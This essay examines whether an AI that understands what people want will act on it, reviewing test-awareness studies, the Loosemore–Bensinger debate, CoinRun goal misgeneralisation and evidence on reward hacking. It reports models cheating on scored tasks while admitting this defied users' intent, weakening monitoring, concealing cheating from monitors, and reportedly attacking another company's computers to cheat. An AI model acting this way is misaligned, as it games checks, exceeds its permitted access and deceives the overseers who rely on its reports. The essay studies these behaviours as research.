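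All 12 models in the study did much better than chance. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. A score of 0.89 means that, given one test record and one non-test record, Opus 4.6 would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 89% of the time. For each of the three companies whose closed models were in the study, the newest model scored highest.

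These scores depend on which records and questions researchers use. All the models tended to judge records as more like real use if a Claude model had written the replies, so a collection with many such records can change the rankings. A set of questions that works well for one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08, which is more than the difference between some of the models.

The researchers treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because asking about tests may make it look for signs of one. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified.

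A model's ability to recognise a test also doesn't prove that it acts differently in one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite stronger evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour in at least some models. When researchers changed the activations associated with this awareness, the models' safety-related behaviour changed too.

One way to approximate real use is to take a real conversation, delete the last reply and have the new model write its own. The earlier replies still come from the original model. *EvalDetectBench* found that the original model's identity still affected whether a conversation looked like real use after the new model replaced the last reply.

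## What do arguments about advanced agents infer from understanding?

Test records exist only for existing systems, so people who argue about far more capable AI systems have to start from general premises, often about what an agent will do if it understands something. One well-known argument is that an observer who knows a competent agent's goal can predict what the agent will bring about without knowing how it will do so. Another is that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would understand what people want from it, and would therefore do it.

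### Predicting the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, made the argument about prediction in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a short essay on chess. He asks what he is predicting when he calls Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, a highly intelligent player. He expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions where Kasparov wins, and the better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he gives to those positions. He can't predict Kasparov's moves. He could guess the best move he can find, but he would guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster in the same position.

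In his other example, he is in a city he doesn't know and a friend is driving him to the airport. He can't predict which way his friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive, and would be just as confident if they had set out from another part of the city. He can predict the destination without knowing the starting point or any of the steps, whereas an astronomer usually predicts where a planet will be by working forward from where it is now.

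The argument can be set out like this:

1. The agent wants to bring about a certain outcome.
2. It plans well, and knows enough about its environment to bring that outcome about.
3. Therefore the outcome will probably occur, even if the observer can't say which actions will lead to it.

The understanding in the second premise is an ability. A friend who follows spoken directions from his phone satisfies the premise as well as one who has memorised the street map. Richens and colleagues' failure rate makes the premise more exact. If the best possible driver would reach the airport in time with probability 0.98, and the friend's failure rate is 0.05, he will get there with probability at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. The calculation also accounts for whether the outcome is achievable, which the examples take for granted. If the only bridge is closed, even the best driver will miss the flight.

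*Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, contains the objection that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, yet about half of a long series of tosses will be heads, and the coin isn't intelligent. Commenters on *Belief in Intelligence* made a similar point about a pinball, which bounces unpredictably but still ends up at the bottom of the machine. These cases show that a predictable result reached by an unpredictable route isn't enough to infer a goal. They don't undermine the argument, which infers the result from the goal. Kenton and colleagues' test also distinguishes the friend from the ball. If someone closes a road, the friend finds another one, but if someone puts a ledge in the ball's way, the ball may stay on it.

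### When the goal is uncertain

The more competent an agent is, the more the result depends on its goal, and the more a mistake about the goal affects an observer's prediction. There is little doubt that Kasparov wants to win a championship game. But suppose he plays a sponsor's young daughter at a charity event, and an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that he means to let her win. Since he can bring about either result, the observer should give her about a 30% chance of winning. A complete beginner playing a grandmaster would lose regardless of what he wanted.

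An observer of a trained AI system usually has only the developers' intentions and a record of the system's behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for a case in which two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The observer then has two predictions of the outcome outside training, and no reason from the training record to prefer either.

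Even an observer who knows an agent's goal can predict only the outcome the goal specifies. The passenger can expect to reach the airport, but he can't infer whether his friend will break the speed limit on the way. Likewise, someone who knew that an AI system wanted to cure a disease couldn't infer how it would find people to test its drugs on. To predict that, an observer has to know what else the system cares about or work out its methods.

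### When understanding is uneven

The friend may know every street but not know that the airline has moved to another terminal. Trained AI systems have similar gaps. Some language models could define a concept but often failed to write an example of it.

Gaps matter more in long tasks. Suppose a task requires five skills, each of which works 95% of the time, independently of the others. The agent then succeeds about 77% of the time. If one of the skills works only half the time, the success rate drops to 41%. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better, but its ability to notice them may also have gaps.

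Good performance in familiar situations doesn't guarantee that the premise holds in a new one. For example, the medical system described by Bellot and colleagues could choose the worse treatment for patients on a second drug if it were wrong about what that drug does. Other agents can also interfere. An observer who knows that two players are equally strong and both want to win still can't predict which one will. An argument that a powerful AI system will get what it wants therefore also needs a premise about how the system compares with whoever is trying to stop it.

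### The nanny with the dopamine drip

The argument that a machine which understands people will do what they want came from Loosemore (2014), a critic of MIRI. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* attacks scenarios in which a machine follows a well-meant instruction with horrible results. In one, a superintelligent machine told to maximise human happiness puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical associated with pleasure. In another, a machine that learned about happiness from pictures of smiling people fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

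Loosemore thinks these stories are incoherent. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. A machine able to overpower humanity would understand people well enough to know that they didn't mean this.
2. It would also know that its own reasoning can go wrong.
3. A machine that knew both things would take people's protests as a sign that its reasoning had gone wrong.
4. Therefore it wouldn't carry out the plan.

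Loosemore argues that the scenarios work only if the machine follows what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, under which no evidence can make it doubt a conclusion it has reached. But an intelligent machine would know that its abstract concepts have vague boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it sometimes has to stop searching for an answer because it has run out of time. Its behaviour would contradict what it knew about itself, and he expects that it would notice this and redesign itself to be safe. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a version of the paper posted on the forum LessWrong, he says more cautiously that the redesign would "(probably)" make it safer.

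He blames the scenarios on designs in which a machine reasons with explicit statements and maximises a number. In the style he prefers, many weak constraints together determine the machine's beliefs and goals, so one badly worded goal can't control its behaviour by itself. He pointed out that there were no human-level machines of the first style, while the world's roughly seven billion people were all examples of the second. The AI systems built since then are mostly neural networks, which he considered closer to his own style, so he has turned out to be largely right on this point.

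Loosemore also discusses machines that check their plans with their programmers. Yudkowsky had worried that a machine might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire them before checking. This is a good question about a machine required to ask first, but Yudkowsky's example was a machine instructed to maximise the programmers' satisfaction, and rewiring their brains would achieve that.

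### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger of MIRI had replied in 2013 to an earlier statement of Loosemore's argument, with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. His genie understands a wish, perhaps better than the person who made it, but acts on the goal its programmers gave it. The programmers had to choose that goal when the machine was still too simple to understand them and they couldn't fully describe human values themselves.

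*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* responds to Loosemore by denying the third premise. If people protest, the machine can correct a false belief, such as the belief that they would agree to the drip, but it won't necessarily change its goal. The paper says that the machine would listen to the protests and understand that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake. It would carry on anyway, because nobody had given it the goal of doing what its programmers want. This could happen even if the machine were as humble about its beliefs as Loosemore wants.

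Bensinger's reply seems right, but it assumes that the content of the machine's goal was fixed early and kept apart from later learning. A defender of Loosemore could reasonably answer that the goal might be stated in concepts the machine keeps learning about. If its goal is to make people happy, and it draws its idea of happiness from the same knowledge it uses for everything else, then learning what people mean by happiness will change what it pursues. Whether Bensinger's assumption holds for a particular system depends on how its developers built and trained it, and a definition of intelligence can't settle that.

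Loosemore's argument therefore needs a stronger notion of understanding than the argument about Kasparov does. The machine's model of what people want has to help determine its goals, not just enable it to say what people want. Bensinger's genie uses its model constantly, for instance to predict how people will react to its plans, but not to choose its goals. A tester who only asked questions about human wishes couldn't tell the genie from a machine that Loosemore would trust.

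### Barnett's argument

Language models reopened the dispute because they gave good answers to such questions long before anyone thought they could overpower humanity. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that GPT-4 counts against some of MIRI's earlier warnings. He grants that MIRI's researchers never thought an advanced AI would fail to understand human values. But in his reading they described two hard problems: specifying a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and getting an AI to care about maximising it. He thinks GPT-4 came close to solving the first, since anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer. He considers this more than understanding, because a system that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing.

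As evidence of what MIRI used to say, Barnett cites a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Barnett doesn't expect language models to fail at a task like this.

Barnett also quotes Soares, who remembers the debate differently. He recalls people arguing that an AI would of course be able to work out what humans value, and that the hard part was making it care. A 2017 MIRI research agenda, also quoted by Barnett, supports Soares. It says that a system has to be deliberately built to pursue the intended goals as well as to figure them out, and points out that people don't reject contraception on learning that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. Bensinger did concede that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected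 AI to handle language so well so early. This matters because his own argument relied on programmers having to choose a goal before the machine could understand them. If a system understands people before it is dangerous, its developers can use that understanding when they train it.

One reply to Barnett is that a function can rate ordinary outcomes well and still fail on the outcomes a powerful optimiser would find. Suppose a language model approves 99% of good plans and 1% of bad ones. If people submit the plans and 90% of them are good, only about one approved plan in 900 is bad. If a machine generates the plans without regard to human wishes and only one in 10,000 is good, 99% of the approved plans are bad, even though the model is just as accurate. In Barnett's defence, a language model that proposes plans mostly proposes the kind people write, which is closer to the first case. He also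 thinks MIRI's own essays implied that the standard was judging as well as a person.

Barnett seems to be right about the narrow historical point, but it doesn't establish how an advanced system would behave. His argument treats understanding as an ability, and a system that gives good answers about human values could be either Loosemore's machine or Bensinger's genie. A year later he restated his view as a claim about behaviour, saying that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. That claim is easier to test than claims about what people believed in 2015.

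### The coin at the end of the level

In these older arguments, programmers write down the machine's goal. Developers of neural networks instead reward behaviour and hope that the network acquires the goal they intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations that a network can acquire a different goal.

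Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

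Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a trained agent keeping its skills in a new situation while pursuing a goal other than the intended one. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Their formal definition requires that the agent earn little reward in the new situation, and that its behaviour there be more consistent with its being an agent with a goal than a device without one, in Orseau and colleagues' sense of those terms.

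Two conditions are necessary. Training has to be varied enough to teach robust skills, and pursuing some other goal during training has to earn about as much reward as pursuing the intended one. "Go right" was such a goal, and it was probably easier to learn than "find the coin". These conditions don't guarantee that the agent will learn the wrong goal, but the researchers think most realistic training would meet them.

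An agent that runs to the right will often hit a coin on the way, so counting coins wouldn't have revealed the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps a great deal. The failure became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. But developers can add the right variety only if they have anticipated the wrong goal the agent might learn. In another of the experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, and nothing in its training determined whether the colour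 or the shape mattered. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

An agent can also learn to pursue a useful step as a goal in itself. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a version of this in language models, which can learn to choose by position if the correct answer in training is always option A.

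An observer who knew that the CoinRun agent's goal was to go right could have predicted where it would end up without predicting its individual jumps. Inferring the goal from the reward would have led to the wrong prediction. The experiment therefore supports Yudkowsky's argument, but also shows how easily its first premise can fail. It provides little evidence about the dispute between Loosemore and Bensinger, which concerns systems that have a model of what people want, because the CoinRun agent had no such model.

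### Cheating and admitting it

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes recent AI models reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing what its designer intended. METR tests what AI systems can do, often on programming and research tasks.

In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and it also stopped the software from measuring how long the calculation really took. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no each time.

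METR also tried adding instructions to the prompt for another task, running o3 20 times with each version.

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| **None** | 80% |
| **Use only methods the designer probably intended** | 95% |
| **Do not cheat** | 80% |
| **Do not reward hack** | 70% |
| **Take no shortcuts, because the result will help Alzheimer's research** | 70% |

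The difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs, so it may be chance. People who attempted METR's tasks earned more for higher scores, but METR knew of just one comparable case among them.

These results are hard to reconcile with Loosemore's third premise, because the model could say that its plan went against the user's wishes, and instructions that spelled out those wishes made little difference. The results are also an exception to Barnett's claim about conduct. But there are reasons for caution. On some tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating did fit the user's intention. It gave its answer about the graphics program after it had produced the plan, so the answer doesn't prove that the user's wishes played any part in its planning. METR also suggests that models might see a test as a game in which unusual solutions are welcome. And o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs across METR's largest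 set of tasks, although it cheated every time on one task in a set where it could read the whole scoring program.

The cause also differs from that of the CoinRun failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which developers reward an imperfect substitute for what they want. In one experiment it cites, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but no better at getting them right. The CoinRun reward was correct, whereas METR thinks o3 probably earned rewards for cheating during training. The habit then carried over to METR's tests, where o3 received no reward for a high score.

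### Evidence from 2026

Cheating continued after o3. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test built to detect it, found explicit cheating by two widely used programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Rogero (2026) collects later evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. MIRI, which published his report, is a party to the dispute, but he includes findings that go against its position.

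According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. Some models cheated after being told not to, and mentioned those instructions in their written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. Cheating also occurs outside tests. The research group Transluce searched records of real programming sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring, and classed nearly 2% as severe cases.

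*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the result most relevant to caring. As Rogero summarises it, the researchers trained o3 on information about what users and developers prefer and what the grading program rewards, then looked at what it did when these conflicted. It strongly favoured what the grader rewards, and more so as its training progressed. This is better evidence than a count of cheating attempts because the researchers supplied the information on both sides and could compare its influence.

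Better understanding also sometimes goes with less cheating. The 2026 study *SpecBench* found that more capable models cheated less overall. Two other studies generally found that they cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models in one study and Anthropic's Claude models in the other. If understanding were enough to make a model comply, cheating should fall steadily as models improve, but the evidence doesn't show that. It doesn't show a steady rise either, so it doesn't support the idea that ability alone drives models away from what people want. According to METR, penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A lower measured rate can therefore mean less cheating or better concealment.

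Some cheating may also be a failure to understand. In a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. He takes this to suggest that models often present their exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A model that sincerely believed its exploit was legitimate would be making the kind of mistake that Loosemore expects better understanding to correct. But a rationale could also be an excuse, and the 72% figure doesn't separate excuses from sincere mistakes.

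Anthropic's experiments suggest that training can change how models act on what they know. Models that learned to cheat in training also became more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the models during training that cheating was allowed worked better, although Rogero notes that the method has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works. One plausible explanation is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to disregard what people want.

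None of these findings supports predicting a model's behaviour from a single goal. Someone who assumed that o3 wanted what its users wanted would have been wrong every time on the task where it always cheated. If they had instead assumed that it would cheat for a high score whenever it could, they would probably have expected far more cheating than the 0.7% on METR's largest set of tasks. An observer could predict better by asking how hard the task is and whether the model can see how its work will be scored. Difficulty matters because Thaman found that models which behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions.
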